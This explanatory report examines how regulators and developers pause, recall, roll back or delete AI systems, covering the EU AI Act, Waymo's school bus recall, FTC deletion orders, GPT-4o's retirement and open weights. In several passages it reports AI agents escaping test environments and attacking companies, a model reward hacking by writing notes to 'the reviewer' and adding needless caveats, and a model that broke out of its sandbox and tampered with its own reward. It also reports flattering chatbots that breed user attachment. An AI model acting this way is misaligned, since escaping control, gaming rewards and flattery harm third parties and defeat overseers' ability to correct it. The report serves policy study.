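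Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but an authority could do little with it against a benefits score today, because it has to find a breach and the detailed requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision. Once those requirements apply, Article 82 will also let authorities act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. That should help with systems like the hospital algorithm, which did what its developer intended.

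The European Commission supervises general-purpose models itself. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and request access, including to source code. *Article 93* then lets it ask a provider to comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

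Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to mitigate a systemic risk across the EU only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The article sets no separate level of evidence for withdrawing a model, although withdrawal is usually the harsher measure. The Commission can also negotiate first and make the provider's promises legally binding, which will probably be quicker than a contested withdrawal.

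The European Commission's AI Office has few people working on AI safety and enforcement. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety, and TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the team that began enforcement had 36 people. TNW adds that it is unclear what would happen if the cybersecurity agency's tests found a serious problem.

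### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

EU officials said on 31 July that Anthropic and OpenAI had told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public knew (Foo, 2026). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October the Commission's AI Office asked both companies about safety, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

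The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the answers. By then, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not announced a formal case.

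The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the EU should update the law to cover the risks of models still in testing. According to a Commission official cited by Punto Informatico, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

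Under that reading, the Commission could act after an escape but could not demand a safer test beforehand. A second argument, based on Article 55, would give it broader powers. That article requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies can reply that a duty covering development has little effect if the Act exempts development. Their argument is strongest for the internal research model that ran most of the agents at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never sold it. It is weaker for models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, at least from the date each went on sale.

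Withdrawal from the market would also have no effect on a model that was never released. If the Commission wins the argument, the useful measure would be a binding commitment on how the companies isolate and monitor their tests.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

US regulation of driverless cars covers every step from compulsory crash reports to a recall and a check on whether the recall worked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required named companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. Under the current requirement, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, a vehicle needed towing, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For certain crashes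 that caused only property damage, the report is due the following month.

The system for reporting and investigating crashes worked as intended after a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had run into the road and suffered minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, and the regulator opened an inquiry within a week of the crash.

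But these rules cover only crashes, so the company doesn't have to report a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The regulator learned of that problem from the news.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new driving software, which reaches most cars by mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta as children get off |
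| 17 October | NHTSA opens a defect inquiry |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | All affected cars receive the correction |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks whether Waymo will file a recall |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB opens its own investigation |
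| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the correction worked |

#### Who noticed

In Austin, Texas, most of the evidence came from school bus cameras that film cars passing illegally. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains that a contractor's staff filter the footage, and the school district's police then decide whether to cite the owner. The district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars by late November and had issued 24 citations by mid-January.

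Waymo's own monitoring also detected an event on 22 September, which the company later identified as the first known case of the fault. When NHTSA opened its defect inquiry in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it had a single media report. It still judged earlier incidents highly likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. That mileage helped justify an investigation before anyone had collected a series of cases.

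Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long included a feature to keep them from blocking buses. The August software changed how they predicted what other road users would do, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus now registered as blocking it and drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and reported no collisions.

#### From a correction to a recall

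Waymo decided on its correction 38 days after the first known event and finished installing it 18 days later. NHTSA opened its inquiry during that time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the inquiry sped up the correction. The recall more clearly looks like a correction made under threat. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had an appropriate correction, whether it would file a recall, and whether it had stopped driving at school times as the district had asked. Waymo chose a recall eight days later.

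NHTSA can also order a recall if it finds a safety defect and the company refuses to act. It can demand evidence before that stage. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, asked for video of every incident, the software version involved, internal analyses, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Failing to answer could lead to a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

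Every car had received the correction more than three weeks before the recall, so the recall did not change any of them. But it put Waymo's account of the cause and the remedy on the public record. This gave the regulator more information for later checking whether the remedy worked than an unannounced update would have.

#### Whether the correction worked

Waymo's software update did not stop its cars from illegally passing school buses in Austin. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported five more incidents there in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but the school district recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, when every car had it.

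NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January the car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The November correction could not have prevented the car's error, because the car was acting on a person's mistaken answer.

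The passings may have had other causes even before November. The fault in the August software cannot explain any violation before its release, yet *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Waymo had found and repaired one real cause, but a regulator needs to count the harm that occurs after a correction, whatever its cause.

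NHTSA eventually did so. It said in its November 2026 notice that most of the incidents it had identified took place after the correction. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the correction, while the regulator had almost a year of incidents afterwards and more people were looking for them, so this does not show that the cars became worse. The new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

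#### Stopping the cars during school hours

The Austin school district asked Waymo to halt its robotaxis while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, a much narrower measure than withdrawal. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The district could send citations but could not order a halt, and Texas law bars local governments from regulating automated vehicles. The NTSB can only recommend changes.

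Waymo argued that its cars behaved better around school buses than human drivers. If so, halting them could increase the danger, because some passengers would ride instead with people who illegally pass buses more often. The district's police replied that about 98% of the drivers they cited in the autumn did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo kept receiving them. But Waymo's fleet meets thousands of school buses a week, far more than any one driver, so neither side's figures show who is safer. That would require the number of violations per encounter for both, and NHTSA's request covers only Waymo's.

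California's motor vehicle department has acted faster. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, 22 days after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The department, which had issued the permits, said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A regulator that issues permits can stop a fleet without first proving a design defect.

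### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has made several companies delete both data they had no right to use and the models trained on it, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC did this because deleting only the data would leave its influence in the models' parameters, and the companies could keep profiting from it.

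In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, whose photo app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those pictures and any models developed with improperly obtained data. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW agreed to destroy algorithms built on data from children whose parents had not consented, and to pay $1.5 million. Settlements with the education platform Edmodo and the camera maker Ring followed in 2023.

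The December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closest to the harms in the benefits office. The company's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in areas with many Black or Asian residents. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and the models built from them. The ban matters more to future customers than the deletion, because without the ban Rite Aid could have bought another system with the same fault.

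These orders mostly came from settlements, so courts have rarely ruled on what the FTC can require of a company that resists. Deletion is also easier to justify for a small model built mainly on unlawful data than for a large general-purpose model trained on only a tiny share of it. A developer would fight much harder to keep the large model, and customers would lose a service that is mostly lawful.

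Model deletion remains legally available as a remedy, but the best-known examples date from 2021 to 2024. The FTC has since become more reluctant to restrict AI companies. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. That order had not required Rytr to delete a model, so the reversal shows a change in enforcement policy but does not end deletion as a remedy.

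### How much proof to require

An authority that acts on weak evidence will sometimes stop a harmless system, and one that waits for strong evidence lets a harmful one run. The costs of the two mistakes can suggest where to set the threshold. Let p be the probability that the system is doing the suspected harm, H the harm that a suspension would prevent if so, and C the cost of the suspension. Then suspension is worthwhile when:

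**p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H**

Suppose a benefits office needs 40 days to investigate the score it uses to assess claims. If the score is faulty, suspending it for that time would prevent 40 wrongful refusals a day, or 1,600 in total. At €1,000 of damage each, that is €1.6 million of damage avoided. If assessing claims by hand for 40 days costs €200,000, the office should suspend the score when the probability of a fault exceeds 12.5% (€200,000 divided by €1.6 million). If it waits until a fault is more likely than not, it will often wait too long.

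Permanent withdrawal costs more because the office would have to replace the score, so it should normally require stronger evidence. The formula also helps explain why operators delay. The office pays C but the claimants suffer H, so an office that counts only its own costs will never find a suspension worthwhile.

The people making the decision must estimate p and H, and one convenient assumption can determine the result, as it did in the FAA's estimate for the 737 MAX. Thresholds fixed in advance leave less room for such assumptions. They work best when they refer to something an outsider can count, such as the share of stopped claims that inspectors clear. They work less well when they require as much judgement as the early warning threshold over which Anthropic and METR disagreed.

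#### The American proposals of 2026

US politicians and companies argued for much of 2026 about what the government should have to prove before it can stop a model. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

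This standard is defensible. Blocking a widely used model would disrupt millions of people and many businesses, and an official might do it for political reasons or on poor evidence. A court can check for both problems. Smaller harms could still fall under consumer protection, product safety and discrimination law.

Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also override some state laws and would not require evaluators to have a licence. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

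The word "imminent" may be the largest problem. Neither a biased benefits score nor a chatbot that encourages self-harm would meet the standard, and the attack on Hugging Face probably would not have met it either. Two weeks before it, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test, so a government lawyer with less information could hardly have persuaded a judge that disaster was imminent.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including compulsory outside testing and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let established companies shape the rules to their own advantage. That objection has some force against requirements that only rich companies can afford, but less against a power to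 stop dangerous training runs, because that power would mainly restrict the companies at the frontier, including Anthropic.

Congress could require different evidence for a short pause than for a lasting ban. An agency that had documented a failed safeguard might suspend a model or a training run for 14 days, but need to persuade a court to extend the suspension. A needless pause would delay the developer by two weeks. The agency could use that time to obtain the logs, because it would struggle to prove that a risk was imminent without them.

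## Restoring an earlier model, and what cannot be undone

Pausing a model does not repair it. Once a company or an authority has decided that a system must change, engineers have to choose how, and the options range from rewording one instruction to destroying the model. O'Brien and colleagues listed such options in 2023. They wanted developers to have mild ones available because a full shutdown can break customers' products, and a company will hesitate to act if a shutdown is its only choice.

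### From a changed instruction to deletion

The 2023 list covers limits on who may use a model, how often, with which functions and for which purposes, as well as several forms of shutdown. It omits changes to a model's standing instructions and includes a return to an earlier version mainly as a fallback for customers. OpenAI used both measures to correct GPT-4o in April 2025.

| Measure | Example | What the company needs beforehand |
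|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Tell a chatbot to stop flattering users | A test that shows whether the fault has gone |
| Filter inputs or outputs | Block text that looks like malware | A classifier with a known rate of false alarms |
| Limit users | Serve only approved customers, or cap requests per hour | Verified identities, and a list of customers who cannot do without the service |
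| Limit functions | Switch off web browsing | A separate switch for each function, and contracts that allow its use |
| Roll back | Restore last month's model | The old version with its settings, and evidence that it still works and lacks the fault |
| Withdraw | Offer no version at all | A fallback, such as older software or trained staff |
| Delete | Destroy the parameters | A record of every copy, and confirmation that investigators no longer need one |

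The mild measures are quick, but they leave the fault in the model's parameters. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to ignore its instructions, and harmful content that a filter doesn't detect still gets through.

A well-chosen limit can still prevent most of the harm. The benefits office could keep using its score to choose which claims to inspect, but forbid staff to stop a payment before the inspection. Honest claimants in the wrongly scored district would be inspected more often than other people, but they would keep their money. OpenAI introduced a limit of this kind in September 2025. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that ChatGPT could from then on switch to a different model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked.

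Once nobody can use a model, deleting it adds little protection, except against theft or a later decision to use it again, and it destroys evidence. Anthropic reran its models to find out why they had attacked real companies, which was possible only because it still had them. A developer should therefore normally keep a sealed copy until any investigation is over.

### Who can act at night

O'Brien and colleagues use an invented incident to illustrate who can authorize a shutdown. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of a model's answers stop matching the questions, and over the next hour the share rises to 30%. An automatic rule suspends the service for all but essential customers when users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. By five, the security team concludes that someone is tampering with customers' requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep,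 but the company's written plan lets the team leader shut the model down without them.

The threshold in this example also affects how soon the service stops. Other software receives most of the answers, so only about one bad answer in ten reaches a person who can rate it. If the rule counts complaints as a share of all answers, 15% bad answers produce at most 1.5% complaints, and the rule can't take effect until the share of bad answers reaches about 30%, an hour later. A threshold of 1% would have stopped the service in the first hour, but ordinary dissatisfaction might also trigger it on a normal day.

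Automatic rules suit fast failures that someone has foreseen. For other failures, O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to halt production. Amazon similarly let its customer support staff take a faulty product off sale. A needless stop costs money, so a company might let many people stop a system but require more evidence and more senior approval to restart it.

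Deployers need the same arrangements. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to decide, before connecting an AI agent to real data, who owns it, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

A developer whose contracts promise a minimum level of service may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model early, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend that these contracts include exceptions for emergencies. They also want contracts to require customers in critical fields to keep a fallback. But a fallback that nobody has used for years may not work. The benefits office could test its fallback by assessing one day's 2,000 claims by hand every few months, which would show how many caseworkers it needs and whether they still know how to do the work.

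### Returning to a checkpoint during training

A change is easiest to reverse before release. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, a habit it had carried over from training tasks that mentioned a reviewer to tasks that didn't. It had also learned to pile disclaimers and caveats onto its answers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what the task was meant to teach.

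Engineers chose a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits. They also changed the training tasks, since the original ones would probably have taught it the same habits again. Anthropic reports the loss only as three days of training and doesn't give a sum of money or a delay to the release. The model had no customers yet, so nobody needed compensation and the rollback didn't disrupt any products.

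How much work such a reversal discards depends on how soon someone notices the fault. Anthropic did not detect a similar tendency in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in its training, when going back would have discarded far more work. A developer also has to save checkpoints often enough to have one from just before the fault appeared.

To test what can happen when flawed tasks stay in training, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 tasks from its real collection that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model misbehaved less before this training, which is good evidence that the flawed tasks caused most of the difference. When Anthropic froze its collection for a month that spring, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and put them back only after repairs.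 The three-day rollback had therefore removed one visible problem but left many others in the training process.

### Knight Capital's failed rollback

Restoring an earlier version can also make things worse, as the trading firm Knight Capital discovered with conventional software in August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock trading, investigated and described the sequence of events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

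Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, ran on eight servers. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. In 2005 engineers moved the code that counted how many shares the router had already traded. Nobody tested Power Peg afterwards, so nobody noticed that it could no longer detect when an order was complete.

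In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. It reused the marker on incoming orders that had once switched Power Peg on. Engineers installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

Before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders.

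Staff searched for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the marker, so those servers began running Power Peg as well. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

The engineers had restored the old software but not the conditions under which it had been safe. The same can happen with a learned system. Suppose the benefits office's old model was built to use yearly income, but the office has since switched to collecting monthly income. If the office restores that model, a claimant's €1,500 a month will be processed as €1,500 a year, and the model may treat the low figure as a sign of hidden earnings. Restoring a model therefore also means restoring its data formats, settings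 and thresholds, and testing the combination on recent cases before using it.

Knight also had no rule for when its technicians should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting would have cost Knight some business that morning, but it would have given the engineers time to find the missed server without losing money while they looked.

### Users who want the old model back

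A system becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many users relied on either. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed most users' access to the older model.

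Protests began within hours. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users within days, or within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these users needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work; some did both. One user called the loss a "huge blow" to a creative business. Many also objected to having no choice, a complaint that tended to appear alongside demands about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the most vocal users felt but not how common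 those feelings were.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said that newer models now offered more warmth and more ways to adjust their style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be half a million.

Business customers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But Wu points out that the most recent fixed version available that way dates from November 2024. OpenAI had offered the later ChatGPT version only under a name that could come to refer to a different version, and removed it four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Customers who had built on that later version could no longer return to it.

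#### When attachment should count

OpenAI did not present the retirement as a response to harm. When no harm is suspected, users' attachment to a model is a good reason to keep it available for longer. Wu argues that a technically better successor may still fail to replace what long-term users valued. Keeping an old model available takes money and staff time, but the company could charge for access, or at least publish a retirement date months ahead.

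When a model is doing harm, the distress and lost work that suspending it would cause users can justify a milder measure or a longer transition. But these losses matter little compared with serious harm to other people, who don't benefit from the users' attachment to the model.

Deciding whether to withdraw a model is hardest when the users attached to it are also the ones at risk. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. People will defend a flattering chatbot partly because it flatters them, so the size of a protest is poor evidence that the model is good for them. But removing a model suddenly can also hurt its users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who had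 cried all morning over the loss of something "like a friend".

A company could restrict the dangerous behaviour at once, for example by sending conversations about suicide to a safer model, and retire the old model over several weeks, with notice and a way to export past conversations. If it cannot restrict the behaviour reliably, the risk of death or serious injury should outweigh the distress users would feel at losing the model abruptly, and the company should tell them where to find help.

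### Open weights cannot come back

All these measures assume that the developer controls the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because nobody can enforce most of the restrictions on copies that other people hold. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

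Precautions therefore have to come before publication. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes how the Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming. It then tested the model on finding and exploiting software flaws, and compared it with a similar version trained without these precautions.

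| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Similar version without the precautions | 90.5% |

Constantin (2026) reports the predecessor's score in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the precautions, the score would have risen 57.5 percentage points from one model to the next. The precautions removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Much of the skill evidently comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

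Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would push hacking ability beyond the best that already exists. Because this standard is relative, it permits stronger open models as closed ones improve, whether or not anyone has fixed the flaws those models can exploit. Defenders do get some warning, because the institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

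A developer can also offer a model only through its own servers for a time before publishing the weights. When Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro in late October, it planned to publish the weights by 4 November, less than two weeks later. Some faults, such as emotional dependence, take longer than that to appear. Six months of hosted use would reveal more faults while the developer could still correct them, but researchers and small companies would have to wait for an open copy.

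Some control remains after a model is published. O'Brien and colleagues observe in an appendix to their report that most large-scale use of AI runs on computers owned by cloud companies, which could detect a harmful deployment and shut it down even when the model is open. This helps most with very large models. K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion parameters, which even at half a byte each would need about 1.5 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. But a criminal group or a foreign state could own enough hardware to run it without a cloud company, and smaller models need much less.

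Permanence also has an advantage. If the benefits office had downloaded an open model, no provider could have changed it without notice or retired it, and the office could have returned to the version it had tested at any time. The users who protested over GPT-4o wanted much the same thing. Moonshot adds that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software. These benefits don't require a model that can attack other people's computers, so they support removing dangerous skills before release rather than keeping models closed altogether.

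### Removing an ability by further training

Developers would like to remove a dangerous ability from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. The usual method, unlearning, trains the model further so that it refuses questions on a topic or answers them badly. O'Brien and colleagues list unlearning among their corrections, but caution that training with human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

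Tests in 2025 and 2026 have mostly supported that caution. Researchers briefly trained models that seemed to have forgotten a subject, often on a small amount of related text, and much of the ability returned. Rewording the questions sometimes recovered it too. Training a model to forget adjusts its parameters until its answers change, and a small change that blocks access to the knowledge is usually enough. Another small change can then restore access.

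Unlearning can still be useful for a hosted model, because users cannot retrain it freely and the developer can add filters. It protects open weights much less, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model. Leaving the material out of the training data, as Moonshot did, has held up better in tests, though someone with enough data and computing power can still teach it to the model. The most reliable way to remove an ability is to return to a checkpoint from before the model acquired it, or to train a new model without the material. Either can take months of work if the material was spread throughout the training data.

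The same difficulty affects people who want a company to remove their personal data from a model's parameters.

### Outputs that outlive the model

After a rollback, the decisions that the faulty model influenced remain in force until somebody reopens them. Reopening them is a separate task from repairing the model and often takes longer, as it did in the Dutch compensation scheme. Copies of the model's outputs also stay in other organisations' files, as the benefits office's fraud flags did.

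The office could trace such copies by attaching a case number and the model version to every flag it sends and keeping a list of recipients. After a rollback, it could tell each agency which flags to delete. An agency that had already refused someone a loan or a licence because of a flag would have to reopen that decision itself.

A model's outputs can also become training data for other models. People post chatbots' answers on the web, where developers collect text for training. Some developers train directly on a competitor's answers, a practice called distillation. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable to improve Kimi K3. Correcting the original model does not remove any fault that passed to a model trained on its outputs. Because Kimi K3's weights are public, even Moonshot could not remove such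 a fault from every copy of Kimi K3.

### When the data have changed

A learned system can also alter the records that people will later use to judge or retrain it. Suppose a police department has ten patrols for two districts, North and South, with equal amounts of crime. Each patrol records 10 crimes a month in either district. The department's model assigns patrols in proportion to each district's total recorded crime. The totals are equal at first, so each district gets five patrols.

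A faulty update then sends eight patrols to North and two to South. After six months the department notices and restores the old model.

| Moment (invented numbers) | Recorded crime, North | Recorded crime, South | Patrols the old model assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 600 | 600 | 5 and 5 |
| At the rollback, after six months | 1,080 | 720 | 6 and 4 |
| One year after the rollback | 1,800 | 1,200 | 6 and 4 |

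The restored model is identical to the one that used to divide the patrols equally, but North now accounts for 60% of the recorded crime, so the model sends 60% of the patrols there. Those patrols then record 60% of the new crime, so the imbalance never corrects itself, and every month's records seem to confirm it. Someone who checked the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong, because it predicts almost exactly where officers will record crime.

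Real patrols would not follow this example exactly. If each extra patrol in a district found fewer new crimes than the one before, the shares would slowly move back towards equality. If the department sent all its patrols to whichever district had the most recorded crime, North would soon have all ten.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this kind of problem the name performative prediction in 2020. Their central formula is:

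**PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ)**

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, z for a case the model is applied to, and ℓ for the size of its error on that case. E is the average over all cases, and D(θ) is the mix of cases that arises once people act on the model's predictions. PR is the model's average error on that mix. With patrols, D depends on θ, whereas with a weather forecast it would not, because a forecast doesn't change the weather. A developer who changes a patrol model therefore also changes the data used to test it.

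The police records accumulate, and they depend on every model the department has ever used. In the basic formula, however, D depends only on the model now in use, so restoring the old θ would also restore the old D. The formula therefore overstates what rollback can undo. Later researchers have extended it to include the history of past models.

The department could delete the six months of records collected while the faulty version was in use. If it did so on the day of the rollback, the totals would be 600 and 600 again, and the patrols would return to five and five. If it waited a year, the totals after deletion would be 1,320 and 1,080, and North would still have 55% of the recorded crime, because the restored model had used distorted records during that year.

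Recording where the patrols went is a better remedy. During the faulty period, North had 480 recorded crimes over 48 patrol-months, and South had 120 over 12. Both come to 10 crimes per patrol-month, so the apparent difference disappears. This works only if the department kept its patrol schedules, and it assumes that officers record crime the same way in both places.

The benefits office's score, which was trained on inspections concentrated in one district, may have become biased through a similar loop. Restoring an older score would not help if the office had trained that one on the same inspections. The office could instead inspect a random sample of claims in every district, which would give it records that no earlier score had influenced.
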